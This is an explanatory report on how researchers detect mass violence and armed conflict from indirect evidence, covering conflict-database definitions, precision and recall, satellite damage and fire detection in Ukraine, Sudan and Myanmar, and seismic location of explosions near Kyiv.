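# Recognising mass violence and armed conflict from indirect evidence with AI

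## What has to be recognised, and what "reliably" means

Researchers and human-rights monitors often have to work out from a distance whether a war or a massacre is under way. When communications with a town are down and nobody can get in, the only evidence that reaches the outside is indirect, such as fires, rubble, ground tremors, power cuts and second-hand reports. Software does a growing share of this work, including specialised detectors that compare satellite images or sort news text. General-purpose language models may also come across signs of war while doing another task. An alarm is a message from any of these systems to a person that mass violence is probably happening.

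Adi Chilo, a village in Tigray in northern Ethiopia, was a case of this kind. In February 2021, three months into the war there, the region was under a communications blackout and largely closed to outsiders. *How can researchers better navigate the profits and perils*, an article from the conflict research programme XCEPT, reports that on 10 February Vigil Monitor, an organisation following the war by satellite, noticed a NASA readout of a single fire in the middle of a road and asked for a rapid-response image. The image showed burnt-out vehicles, houses and food stocks, and at first looked like the aftermath of a battle. But the buildings had burned from the inside out, with no scorched ground between them, as if someone had gone door to door. The team compared images from several dates with witness testimony, social media and press reports, and concluded that there had been two incidents.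 An ambush of security forces on 9 February had wrecked the vehicles, and the same forces seem to have burned homes and grain stores in revenge the next day.

The fire reading was correct under both interpretations. Almost all the difficulty in this subject lies in drawing the right conclusion from such a reading.

### What counts as a conflict or a mass killing

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, sorts organised violence by who uses force against whom. A state-based armed conflict needs a government on at least one side, a stated dispute over government or territory, and at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. At 1,000 deaths, UCDP calls it a war. Fighting between organised groups that are not governments is a non-state conflict if it kills at least 25 people in a year. One-sided violence is the deliberate use of armed force against civilians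 by a government or a formally organised group, with at least 25 deaths in a year. Uppsala University's *UCDP record number of conflicts between states* puts the toll of one-sided violence in 2025 at around 76,500, the highest since 1994. The 25-death threshold applies to each pair of opponents separately. If two rebel groups each fight the government and each set of clashes kills 20 people, UCDP records no conflict despite the 40 deaths, but it would record one if fighting between the government and a single group killed 25.

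ACLED, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, records single events, each on one day at one named place, and leaves users to decide which events add up to a war. It sets no minimum number of deaths, whereas UCDP records an incident only if it caused at least one direct death.

The Early Warning Project of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum sets the highest threshold. It counts a mass killing when an armed group's deliberate actions kill, within a year, at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians whom it targeted as members of a particular group in the same country. Deliberate actions include forced starvation and forced relocation if the perpetrators could have expected them to cause widespread death.

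The same incident can therefore meet one project's definition but not another's. In March 2022 Malian soldiers and the Wagner Group, a Russian private military contractor, killed 500 people in the town of Moura. If those were deliberate killings of civilians, the death toll was twenty times UCDP's threshold for one-sided violence. ACLED counts both a massacre of that size and a skirmish without casualties as events. Yet the Early Warning Project's *State of the World* review for 2022 found no new mass killing in Mali, because no single perpetrator appeared to have intentionally killed more than 1,000 civilians that year. The same review judged that Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilians met every criterion except the one requiring the attackers to come from the same country. The project excludes cross-border killing because it can forecast domestic killing more reliably, and it adds that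 this is not a moral judgment.

Oromia, also in Ethiopia, is the more worrying case for anyone building a detector. Some sources put civilian deaths there above 1,000 in 2022, but telecommunication cuts, restricted access and fear of retaliation made reporting difficult, and it was often unclear which armed group had carried out an attack. The project, which presumes in doubtful cases that nothing has changed, did not conclude that a new mass killing had begun. That presumption is sensible for a historical dataset, but it means that a blackout can keep an event out of the record that people later use to score detectors.

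The thresholds also fit badly with satellite evidence, because the databases are poor at recording burning, the trace that shows best from orbit. If soldiers burn an empty village and nobody reports a death, UCDP records no event. ACLED would probably file the burning under "looting/property destruction", a category that it treats as background to political violence and does not collect comparably across countries.

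### Four questions that run together

The question "Is there a massacre in this town?" combines several others: whether something has changed on the ground, whether violence caused the change, how large the violence was, who committed it, and how the law classifies it.

An analyst can often answer the first question from sensor data alone, given usable images from before and after. Software can do this too. LMU Munich's *Using public satellite imagery* (2026) describes a method that automatically detects destroyed buildings from the next available satellite image.

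Most sensors cannot answer the second question by themselves. TUM's *Satellite based detection of building destruction in war*, on the same Munich method, says the researchers validated it on Mariupol, Gaza and the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut. The Beirut explosion was an industrial disaster, so the method's success there supports its use as a damage detector but also shows that correctly detecting rubble does not establish whether anyone attacked. Nova's *Сателитът като свидетел* (2026), a Bulgarian broadcaster's explainer, notes that an image can show a destroyed building without revealing what destroyed it or who was behind it. Context often fills this gap without anybody noticing. Conflict Ecology's *Automated satellite damage assessment for armed conflict* (2026) maps damaged buildings in Iran and Lebanon from 28 February 2026 until the ceasefires there. Everyone knew that those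 countries were at war, so the question of cause was mostly settled before the software ran, but a detector that watches places at peace lacks that context.

The pattern of damage sometimes points to a cause, as the separate fires at Adi Chilo did. But people had to work that out, and they changed their minds before they did. Their first reading would have led to a different entry in the record, because when civilians die in the course of a battle, ACLED adds them to the battle's death toll and leaves its column for the targeting of civilians blank.

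To measure the size of an event, analysts can count buildings in satellite images but rarely the dead, and death counts from other sources are also unreliable. ACLED (2020) warns that all reported fatalities are estimates and that no source is consistently reliable. These estimates can differ enormously. For South Sudan between October 2017 and September 2018, Good Judgment Open's *Early Warning Project Question Resolutions* gives both ACLED's count of 497 civilian deaths and a later study's figure of 23,922 deaths. The second figure is not limited to civilians targeted in attacks, but no plausible adjustment for that difference would settle how many died. Attribution, which means establishing what caused a change and who did it, can also remain unresolved. ACLED uses the label "Unidentified Armed Group" partly because some perpetrators take care to remain unknown.

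Whether violence legally counts as genocide is a separate question. The 1948 UN convention requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnical, racial or religious group in whole or in part, and no sensor can detect intent. The Early Warning Project gives this as its reason for not forecasting genocides as such. Imagery can still be important evidence. Mansfield (2025), in *Understanding Conflict through Satellite Imagery*, credits it with a pivotal role in the US State Department's determination that the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group, and allied militias had committed genocide. Officials made that determination, using imagery as one part of their evidence.

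### Detecting is not forecasting

Detection means inferring that an event has happened or is happening, whereas a forecast concerns one that has not happened yet. People call both "early warning", so they are easy to confuse. The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities* reports that in December 2025 the Early Warning Project gave India a 7.5% chance of a mass killing before the end of 2026, the fourth-highest risk among 168 countries. Events in India alone cannot prove that figure wrong. Testing it requires many such forecasts, across countries and years, to see whether about that share come true. An alarm about Adi Chilo on 10 February 2021, however, is either true or false. Detection and forecasting can use the same instruments. Academics used radar images and road-traffic data to conclude that the Russian troops on Ukraine's border were preparing to invade, which was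 a forecast even though everything they observed had already taken place.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a system watches 1,000 villages for a week, and attackers strike 20 of them. The figures are invented, to show how the measures work.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alarm | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the system flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without an event that the system flags anyway, here 49 of 980, or 5%. People often mistake this for the share of alarms that are false, which in this example is 75%. The two differ so much because the base rate, the share of villages with an attack, is only 2%. Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because a system that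 never raised an alarm would be right 98% of the time.

Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more of the 20 attacks but usually adds to the 49 false alarms.

The table omits latency, the time between an event and its detection or confirmation. ACLED publishes weekly, which is quick for a database compiled by hand, but the University of Texas's *Tracking Recent Conflict in Gaza, Ukraine, and Uganda using Satellites* considers its delay too long for real-time information. Formal verdicts take far longer. The Early Warning Project's *Mass Killing Onsets and Endings through 2023*, published in late August 2024, announced a mass killing by Islamist militants in Burkina Faso and dated its start to 2019.

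All of these measures also depend on ground truth, the best available record of what happened, which is usually based on reports. If a satellite system finds a burned village that no journalist or witness described, the finding counts as a false alarm. Low measured precision can therefore mean either that the detector is bad or that the record is incomplete.

Whether the system in the table is "reliable" depends on what its users do with an alarm. If they order another image after each one, they buy 65 images, 49 of them for false alarms, and get a closer look at 16 of the 20 attacks. Many monitoring groups would accept that. Vigil Monitor ordered its image of Adi Chilo on the basis of one fire. If users instead publish each alarm as a warning, they falsely announce attacks on 49 villages in a week, and people may flee, retaliate or stop listening to warnings. Publishing accurate information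 can also do harm. Nathaniel Raymond, who worked on Harvard's Satellite Sentinel Project, says that its 2012 report on road construction and troop deployments in southern Sudan contributed to the kidnapping of 29 Chinese road builders by rebels. A claim that a detector "works" is therefore incomplete unless it states the intended use and how many errors are acceptable for that use.

### Two expectations

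Supporters of automated monitoring expect it to reveal violence that reporters miss. In Space.com's *'The violence leaves a mark'*, Valerie Sticher, a political scientist at the University of Zurich and lead author of a study that appeared in *Nature* in September 2026, argues that the large conflict datasets rest mostly on media reports, which are not always available or reliable and tend to focus more on the number of people killed than on the number of houses destroyed. Satellites cover wide areas repeatedly. Hannes Mueller, a conflict researcher at the Spanish National Research Council who took no part in the study, adds that when Myanmar's military clears a village, it frequently kills everyone there, leaving no witnesses, but it usually also destroys the village, which is visible from space. If he is right, satellite imagery provides strong evidence of some of the worst massacres, for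 which there is little testimony.

The example in the same article is less clear-cut than the argument. In 2017 the army murdered several hundred Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, in the village of Chut Pyin. Survivors who fled to Bangladesh reported the massacre, and satellite data later corroborated it by showing the burned houses. Sticher does say, however, that for the closed-off area as a whole, the imagery was the earliest reliable information available outside. Mueller also points out that satellites often photograph a place only after somebody has taken an interest in it. For example, there are no archival images of the Syrian city of Homs from before the army shelled it. In *Toward the Remote Monitoring of Armed Conflicts*, Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle (2023) had argued for building detectors on free images that are less sharp but more frequent, which should ease that problem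 but would miss smaller damage.

The more cautious view is that such systems can only pre-sort material for human analysts. On this view, better detectors would find more changes faster, but establishing cause, scale and perpetrator would still require witnesses, local knowledge and someone who notices that the burn marks do not connect. The XCEPT article lists misinterpretation among the field's major problems and describes false correlations as a common pitfall when people read imagery out of context. According to News.at's *Forscher wollen Konflikte mit Satellitendaten analysieren* (2026), Sticher's study is about combining satellite data with media reports, so even the optimists do not propose relying on images alone.

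Both expectations can be true, and Adi Chilo fits both because an automatic reading came first and people did nearly all of the rest. But either could be wrong without the other. The hopeful one holds only if there are alarms about events that nobody had reported and that later checks confirm. The cautious one would be doubtful if alarms were repeatedly right about cause and perpetrator before any analyst had looked at them.

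## Detecting fires and destroyed buildings by satellite

Most satellite detectors for war damage compare measurements of the same ground from different dates and flag the places where the difference is unusually large. This is called change detection. But ground changes for many reasons besides war, and much of the research described below is about how to filter out those other changes.

The software lines up the images so that each pixel covers the same ground on every date, corrects for differences in brightness, and gives every pixel or small tile a change score. It flags those that score above a threshold and usually discards any outside known buildings or settlements. The data used to calculate the score depend on the sensor.

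### Light, echoes and heat

An optical image records reflected sunlight in several colour bands, often including near-infrared, which lies just beyond visible red. USC Dornsife's *Spatial scientists use satellite technology to detect and — eventually — prevent genocide* describes a very simple way to detect the burning of Rohingya villages in Myanmar from optical images. The huts have roofs of dried plant material, which reflects infrared light. The method detects the drop in a village's infrared reflectance from one day to the next when someone burns it.

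Simple rules like these are harder to apply to sharper images. When pixels are half a metre wide, a lower sun or a tilted camera can change how a street looks about as much as a shell does. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (2024) explains that traditional pixel-by-pixel methods struggle at high resolution for this reason, and that most of the best current methods use deep neural networks. Researchers train such a network on many pairs of images labelled by people, until its score depends more on rubble than on shadows.

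Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and are largely unaffected by cloud. A standing wall tends to return a strong, steady echo, while rubble tends to return a weaker or more erratic one. Software can compare the strength of the echoes alone or also their phase, which is the point in the wave's cycle at which each echo arrives. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, note that phase comparisons are generally more accurate and can detect changes far smaller than a pixel, but are complicated to produce and lose some resolution. They wanted anyone to be able to run their detector on Google Earth Engine, an online platform that does not carry phase data, so the detector uses strength alone.

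The simplest radar detector in this literature is the pixel-wise t-test, which a researcher named Ballinger built on the same platform. A t-test asks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. In its textbook form, for a single pixel, it is

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{after} - \bar{x}_{before}}{s\,\sqrt{1/n_{before} + 1/n_{after}}}$$

where the two averages are of echo strength, *s* is the pixel's usual fluctuation and each *n* is a number of images. Dividing by *s* means that a pixel whose echo always wanders, such as one over a field, must shift further than a pixel over a steady wall before it raises a flag. The *n* terms mean that the evidence becomes firm only as more images arrive after the attack.

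Thermal sensors measure heat from the ground. Most of the work on war fires uses VIIRS, an instrument on three American satellites that together pass over a place three to five times a night. *Conflict monitoring with VIIRS Nightfire* (Dingemanse, Zhizhin and Cerra, 2026) uses a version of its data that marks a pixel as hot if its infrared signal is more than four standard deviations above the background average. The hot spot can be tiny, less than a square metre for a gas flare and somewhat over ten for a forest fire. But the pixel is 750 metres across, and the source could be anywhere inside it. The fire also has to be burning when the satellite passes.

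| Sensor | Pixel size | New image | Cloud | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp commercial optical | 30–50 cm | Irregular, often only on order | Blocks the view | High |
| PlanetScope optical | 3 m | Almost daily | Blocks the view | Commercial |
| Sentinel-2 and Landsat optical | 10 m and 30 m | Every 5–8 days or so | Blocks the view | Free |
| Sentinel-1 radar | 10 m | Regular, but detectors pool many images | Little effect | Free |
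| VIIRS thermal | 375 or 750 m | Several times a night | Hides many fires | Free for research |

The sharpest satellite images are the least reliably available to monitors. *What I Learned from Geolocating 1,000 Satellite Images*, written by an imagery analyst for E-International Relations, notes that Google Earth Pro may go months or years without updating an area. *Improving Satellite Monitoring of Armed Conflicts*, by Bennett, Van den Hoek and colleagues, adds that companies generally release the sharpest images selectively or for a fee, and that these images tend to show cities and infrastructure. Companies and governments can also withhold them. Part of the shortage is technical, because a satellite cannot transmit images of everything it flies over. According to *'The violence leaves a mark'*, some companies now run image analysis on board to select which images to send down. This might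 produce more images of places before anyone has taken an interest in them.

### Rubble that stays put

*Monitoring war destruction from space using machine learning* (Mueller, Groeger and colleagues, 2021) is now mainly of historical interest, though Dietrich's team calls it seminal. Mueller's team trained a neural network on images of six Syrian cities from 2011 to 2017, with pixels about 50 centimetres wide. The network compared pre-war and later images of patches roughly 32 metres square. The correct answers came from UNOSAT, the United Nations Satellite Centre, whose analysts mark damaged buildings by hand on very sharp images. Most of the detectors in this section are trained or tested on UNOSAT's marks.

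UNOSAT had assessed each city only two to four times, which gave far too little data to train on. Hardly anybody was rebuilding in those years, so Mueller's team assumed that a building marked as destroyed in 2014 was also destroyed in every later image, and that one intact in 2016 had been intact in every earlier one. They left out the patches whose state they could not infer from this. That left about 2.3 million labelled patches, of which some 51,000 showed destruction.

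A second program used the same persistence to help remove errors afterwards. It took the network's scores for a patch, for the patches around it, and for up to two earlier and two later images. Something that only looks like rubble, such as an odd shadow, is usually gone in the next image, while a collapsed house is still there. Average precision, which is precision averaged over the range of possible thresholds, rose from 24.5% for the network alone to 28.7% with the neighbouring patches and 42.5% with the other dates as well. The final figure was 68.0% for Hama and 11.7% for Daraa, where only 1% of the labelled patches were destroyed.

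Part of that gain comes from images taken after the one being assessed, which are available to a historian of the war but not to someone who needs an immediate alert. The team had 22 wartime images of Aleppo spread over several years, so "two images later" could mean months.

Mueller and colleagues showed that measured precision depends heavily on the test sample. On an artificial sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches, the same network had an average precision of 86% instead of 24.5%, and most earlier studies had tested on such balanced samples. They also checked their scores against evidence from outside UNOSAT, 731 bombings that a website had mapped from reports. Scores in the affected patches rose after a bombing by 29% or 37% of the average score, depending on the version of the model. They still recommended that people verify the output wherever an application needs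 high precision.

### Screening a whole country by radar

Humanitarian organisations cannot afford to buy sharp images of every Ukrainian town every month. Dietrich and colleagues instead used free data from Sentinel-1, a European radar mission. For each pixel, their model compares the radar echoes from a three-month period with those from 2020 and estimates the probability of damage. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on places that UNOSAT had marked as damaged and tested it on marked places left out of the training. For examples of undamaged ground, they used the same places in 2021, before the full-scale invasion.

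| Threshold | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 84.6% | 22.0% |
| 0.655 | 90.3% | 46.5% | 2.7% |

The stricter threshold removes almost nine in ten false alarms, but also nearly half of the correct detections. Dietrich's team chose a threshold of 0.655 for its national map to reach 90% precision, but suggests a lower one for anyone looking for individual cases of damage that others have missed. Judging by the figures, about a third of the test cases were damaged, a far higher share than in the country as a whole, so precision in ordinary use would be lower.

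Using each place as its own control is useful because the building, the street and the angle of the radar stay the same. But every control is a site that was later damaged, in a town that UNOSAT chose to assess. The test is therefore a poor guide to how often the model raises false alarms in farming villages or in towns far from the fighting.

On the same test, the pixel-wise t-test had a recall of 76.3%, against 84.6% for the trained model. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.4% against the model's 74.9%, which implies a precision of about 62% for the t-test. The team also reports an "AUC" of 75.7% for the t-test and 81.3% for the model. AUC normally measures performance across all thresholds, but 81.3% is exactly the average of the model's success rates on damaged and undamaged places at a threshold of 0.5, so the comparison seems to hold only at that threshold. If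 so, the t-test wrongly flagged about 25% of undamaged places and the model 22%. The model did better, but the t-test, a formula that anyone can check by hand, came fairly close in a comparison run by the model's own developers.

LMU says the Munich detector mentioned earlier, a newer radar method, needs no labels or other training data, only public radar images. It also reports that the method recovered both the timing and the pattern of the destruction in its three test cases. If these results hold up elsewhere, they matter a good deal, because labels are scarcest in the wars that get the least attention.

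Other researchers combine optical and radar sensors. GIS Resources' *Researchers Integrate Optical and Radar Satellite Data for Conflict Damage Detection*, a trade report, describes a peer-reviewed study from March 2026 in which combining them improved detection of damaged buildings in Ukraine. This is as expected, since radar fills the gaps that cloud leaves in optical images, and an optical image can show that a change in the radar echo over a field was caused by harvesting. Combining them helps less where a building is too small for either sensor.

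### Burn scars within a day

A detector that pools three months of radar images is too slow to raise an alarm. Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025), in *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, aimed for about a day. They used images from PlanetScope, a commercial constellation with three-metre pixels, and a variational autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses each image tile into a short list of numbers, here 128 of them, and then tries to rebuild the tile from the list. It can do so only if the list captures what kind of surface the tile shows, and nobody has to label anything. Once the network is trained, the software converts a tile from before the attack and the same tile from afterwards into lists *a* and *b* and computes the distance between them:

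$$d = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and grows as the surface changes. Atwal's team trained the network on images of floods, burn scars and other disasters from a general collection, so it had not been trained on fires in Sudan.

They tried it at five places: Gandahar Market in Omdurman after a reported airstrike, part of the city of El Fasher, and three villages near El Fasher that were burning on 13 April 2024. The last two columns of the table give the area under the precision–recall curve for the autoencoder and for IR-MAD, an older statistical method. This area measures performance over all thresholds.

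| Site | Precision | Recall | Area, autoencoder | Area, IR-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandahar Market | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| El Fasher | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Muqrin | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Jaranga | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Sarafaya | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In El Fasher and Jaranga, about two in five flagged tiles were false alarms. Most came from ground that earlier fires had already blackened and from debris that resembles char, which is a problem in a city under repeated attack. Extra colour bands and longer image sequences helped only slightly, and in El Fasher they made the results slightly worse.

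These scores measure how well the software outlines the burned part of a place already known to have burned, not whether it can discover an attack. Atwal and colleagues started with attacks that human rights organisations, witnesses and databases had already reported, then kept only those that involved fire and had a cloudless, well-aligned image within 24 hours. They acknowledge this and say that the system is meant to verify reported incidents. The test is fair for that purpose, but using the system as an alarm would require knowing how many tiles it flags on a normal day in the hundreds of towns where nothing has happened.

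The promised 24 to 30 hours start when the satellite takes the picture, which may be well after the attack. Delivering the image takes 18 to 20 of those hours, and the computing only two to four. The team assumed clear skies and did not test how much delay cloud or misaligned images would add.

Thermal sensors are quicker, since VIIRS passes every night, but their readings are much harder to interpret. Dingemanse's team compared hot spots with UNOSAT's damage counts in 15 assessments of Ukrainian settlements. The density of hot spots accounted for 78% of the variation in the density of damage, although the relationship was weaker where damage was light. The team then screened Ukraine's larger settlements and labelled 90 as likely damaged. Hot spots increased in 86% of these as the front line drew nearer. They decreased in 6%, mostly because factories had produced most of the heat signal before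 the war.

A settlement made that list only if it had more than 30 hot spots in total, averaged more than 2.5 per square kilometre, and spent at least one week within five kilometres of the front. The last condition excludes many ordinary fires, but it can be applied only where someone is already mapping the front. Kyiv and Odesa did not pass the density threshold, although Russia attacked both extensively. Dingemanse and colleagues say the method cannot yet detect events in near real time.

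Heat can also be informative when it stops. The Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol gave off steady heat before the war. The sensors detected only sporadic fires there during the siege, and nothing after Russian forces captured the plant.

Where there is no front line to filter by, researchers can compare a season's fires with those of normal years. allAfrica's *Sudan* reports on a March 2026 study by Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab of farming villages around El Fasher, the area where Atwal's team found its three villages. Fire activity there in 2024 was more than 330% above the level of the previous five years. The lab checked this against sharp images and vegetation data, and concluded with "high confidence" that the Rapid Support Forces had burned at least 41 villages between the end of March and mid-June 2024. One village was struck at least seven times. Cultivated land within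 two kilometres of the villages shrank from an average of 7.16 square kilometres to 1.25. The study provides much stronger evidence than any of the automatic scores above, but it relied on analysts working through several kinds of data and appeared nearly two years after the fires.

A more modest use of VIIRS is to establish when a place was destroyed, which lets an investigator match the damage to testimony. A Belfer Center article on violence between communities in Ethiopia, a kind of violence that news reports badly undercount, uses it to date the destruction of a town in the Konso Zone to 17 November 2020.

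### Damage maps beside casualty reports

In *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data*, the *Nature* study mentioned earlier, Sticher, Bara and colleagues (2026) use existing damage data rather than a new detector. They overlay the data on databases of reported deaths to find out what each can correct in the other.

Sticher's team takes the 2017 massacre at Chut Pyin as its first example. Reports of the deaths gave no location more precise than the village. The team overlaid the areas that UNOSAT had marked as destroyed on a map of where people had lived. One part of the village was in ruins and another was untouched. Since the soldiers had killed people and burned their homes in the same operation, the deaths probably occurred in the ruined part. The pattern points to ethnic targeting, with Rohingya residents killed and ethnic Rakhine residents probably spared.

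They did something similar for the whole of Rakhine State, where 281 of the deaths reported at the height of the killing (13%) had no location more specific than the state. The team collected VIIRS fire detections from 25 August to 9 September 2017, kept those within 500 metres of a settlement, and checked each against sharper images for scorch marks or collapsed roofs. All the confirmed fires were in three townships where killings had already been reported, so the unlocated deaths probably happened there too. This narrows the area but doesn't link any death to a particular village, and it works only because killing and burning went together in that campaign.

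In the two worst-hit townships, every reported killing fell in the first week, but destruction continued for at least six months. The authorities bulldozed burned villages and cleared vegetation, which made it harder for the surviving Rohingya to return. An alarm based on deaths alone would have stopped by early September, while the authorities were still making the expulsion permanent.

Little of the work on Myanmar was automatic, although it is often cited in support of automated monitoring. UNOSAT's analysts drew the damage maps by hand, and Sticher's team verified the fires by eye. Their first image dated from 31 August, six days after the campaign began. The automatic part of the study is from Ukraine, where the team used a national damage map based on radar phase. They selected populated places that changed hands between May 2022 and October 2023 and then stayed under the same control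 for at least two months. In the month of the change, 70.5% of the places that Russia gained had newly damaged buildings, compared with 43.9% of those that Ukraine regained. Among places with damage, the typical amount was about twice as high in those that Russia gained.

This finding about patterns of destruction could not have come from a database of deaths, and it depended on the text-based record of territorial control as much as on the radar. How much it reveals about each army's conduct is less certain. If defenders withdraw from a town, the attackers have less reason to shell it, so part of the gap may reflect differences in how the two sides gave up ground.

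The totals behind such maps are also uncertain. Sticher's team counted 246,777 likely damaged buildings in Ukraine up to October 2023. Dietrich and colleagues found more than 400,000 up to February 2024, or 2.7% of all buildings larger than 50 square metres. Four more months of war explain some of the difference. The rest presumably comes from the choice of radar signal, threshold and rule for when a damaged pixel counts as a damaged building.

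Besides overlaying finished data, Sticher and colleagues envisage training models on images and text together, which might let the models recognise ethnic cleansing from a combination of faint signs. They call this a research frontier and say nobody has yet applied such models to conflict research.

### What these sensors get wrong

Farmland is the most common source of false alarms in both radar and thermal data. Around Chernihiv, the Dietrich model marked ordinary fields as damaged because ploughing and harvesting change the radar echo and the model was trained only on settlements. Discarding detections outside building outlines removes most of these errors, but in Chernihiv it also removed one correct detection because the map of buildings was incomplete. In thermal data, the false alarms come from burning stubble, which is common in Ukraine, where about 70% of the land is agricultural.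 The country also had an extreme wildfire season in 2024. Dingemanse's team suspects that military activity started many of those fires but cannot prove it. The temperature contrast between land and water, rather than fire, probably caused some of the team's hot spots along the Dnipro river.

Optical detectors are especially sensitive to weather and season. Mueller and colleagues list snow, vegetation and the angle of the sun among the differences that cause errors in a network trained on few images. Their pre-war picture of Aleppo was taken in June, so any winter image differs from it almost everywhere. Repeated images help because rubble is still visible after snow has melted.

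Checking repeated images does not rule out lasting changes with peaceful causes. A block that a developer has demolished looks much like one that artillery has destroyed, and a new roof on an old house is also a change. Once people start to rebuild, a detector that assumes destroyed buildings stay destroyed will carry errors from one image to the next. Interpreting a change therefore depends on context. Sticher's team could treat the bulldozing in Rakhine as part of an attack on the Rohingya because they knew who had lived there and why they had left. The same images from a peaceful country would suggest site clearance.

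Missed damage is harder to count because nobody compiles a list of it. Dietrich's model missed small buildings that UNOSAT had marked, and the Sudan autoencoder missed fires smaller than a pixel. Partial damage is hard to detect even at half-metre resolution. Mueller's team trained only on buildings that UNOSAT classed as completely destroyed, because lesser damage was not always visible from above. Thermal sensors can miss even large fires. Ukrainian drones twice set fire to the Russian oil refinery at Tuapse, and VIIRS recorded neither fire. Cloud covers Ukraine more than 80% of the time in December and less than 50% in August, so a winter drop in detected fires may be due only to cloud.

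These misses are more common in outlying areas. Sticher and colleagues point out that houses there are smaller, further apart and surrounded by vegetation, which makes their destruction harder to detect in the free, coarser images. News reports also cover cities more, so the two sources tend to miss the same villages, which weakens the case for using one to fill gaps in the other. Traces of destruction also fade over time. A satellite image from September 2025, published by Human Rights Watch (2026), shows vegetation growing over much of the burned village of Hoyyar Siri in Myanmar. A detector with no earlier image of the village would find mostly vegetation.

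Higher resolution will not help detect killings that leave buildings intact. If gunmen shoot the inhabitants of a village but leave the houses standing, the roofs and radar echoes do not change, and there is no fire to detect. Heavy destruction also does not always mean mass death. Sticher's team compared Mariupol and Sievierodonetsk, two Ukrainian cities that Russian bombing and shelling devastated and that look much alike on a damage map. Russian forces had almost encircled Mariupol within a week of the invasion, before most people could leave, and a great many died. The ground assault on Sievierodonetsk came three months later, and only 10–15% of the pre-war population remained by the time the violence peaked.

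## Detecting explosions, blackouts and sudden changes in movement

Satellites pass over a town at intervals, so an image can show that shelling has damaged it but rarely the minute the shelling began. Seismometers, which measure ground vibrations, record continuously from the ground and can register a shell exploding tens of kilometres away within seconds, even if it lands in a field and destroys nothing. Other continuous records, such as a town's brightness at night or the activity on its phone network, change when something disrupts people's lives. They are weaker evidence of violence because many other things also cause such disruption.

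### How an array locates an explosion

An explosion sends waves through the ground and the air. P-waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground in the direction of travel, move at roughly 6 kilometres per second. S-waves, which shake the ground from side to side, move at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second. The blast also produces infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear and travels through the air at about 0.34 kilometres per second. At a station 100 kilometres away, the P-wave arrives after about 17 seconds, the S-wave after about 29 seconds and the infrasound after almost five minutes.

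The gap Δ*t* between the P-wave and the S-wave gives the distance:

$$D = \Delta t \cdot \frac{v_P\, v_S}{v_P - v_S}$$

With the speeds above, a gap of 12 seconds means a distance of about 100 kilometres.

Finding the direction of a seismic wave requires an array, a group of seismometers a few kilometres apart. A wave from the east reaches the eastern instruments first, and the delays across the group show which way it is travelling. Adding the recordings together after correcting for the delays also makes a faint signal stand out, because random noise largely cancels. Arrays work best when the source is far enough away that the wavefront is almost straight when it arrives. This makes them well suited to searching for nuclear tests, which is what governments built many of them for.

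The wavefront from a nearby shell is curved, and its delays do not fit any single direction. Dando, Goertz-Allmann and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data*, borrowed a method from earthquake research instead. Most of them work at NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests. For each sensor *i*, their software divides the average signal over 0.3 seconds by the average over 3 seconds. This ratio, *f*, jumps when a wave arrives. The software then tries every point *x* on a map grid with one-kilometre spacing and every possible time *t*. In simplified form, it computes

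$$C(x,t) = \sum_i \left[ f_i^{P}\big(t + T_i^{P}(x)\big) + f_i^{S}\big(t + T_i^{S}(x)\big) \right]$$

where *T* is the time that the wave should take from *x* to sensor *i*. If there really was an explosion at *x* at time *t*, the jumps line up and the sum is large. For any other point or time, most of them miss. When the sum passes a threshold, the software logs an explosion at the best-fitting point.

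Infrasound can help locate an explosion more precisely because it travels more slowly than seismic waves. A timing error of one second shifts the estimated distance by several kilometres if the wave came through the ground, but by only 340 metres if it came through the air. However, wind and temperature change the speed of sound. The team allowed for speeds from 0.325 to 0.37 kilometres per second, a difference of 37 seconds over 100 kilometres. Wind can also carry the sound away from the sensors, and the team found a clear infrasound signal for only 29% of the explosions it studied. Some explosions appeared only in the infrasound data, probably because they were high above the ground, far away or small.

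### What the sensors recorded around Kyiv

The Malyn array, about 100 kilometres north-west of Kyiv, has 24 seismometers spread over 27 kilometres. Ukraine operates it as part of the global network for detecting nuclear tests, and it was close to the Russian advance on the capital. Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, Dando's team logged 1,282 explosions in an area of roughly 300 by 222 kilometres, which included parts of the Kyiv, Zhytomyr and Chernihiv provinces. The daily count averaged 29 until the end of March and peaked at 64 on 7 March. It fell to two on 1 April, the day before Russia's reported withdrawal from the region.

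The team estimates that, within 100 kilometres of the array, the software locates explosions to within five kilometres and times them to within a second. During a missile attack on the railway station in the town of Malyn on 20 May, it registered three explosions, 12 seconds apart, almost four hours before the mayor announced the attack. Its automatic location was 1.4 kilometres from the crater. Analysts got within 100 metres by going through the signals by hand and adding the sound waves.

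The detection range increases with the size of the explosion. The array would not have detected the smallest explosions in the catalogue if they had happened at Chernihiv, 170 kilometres away.

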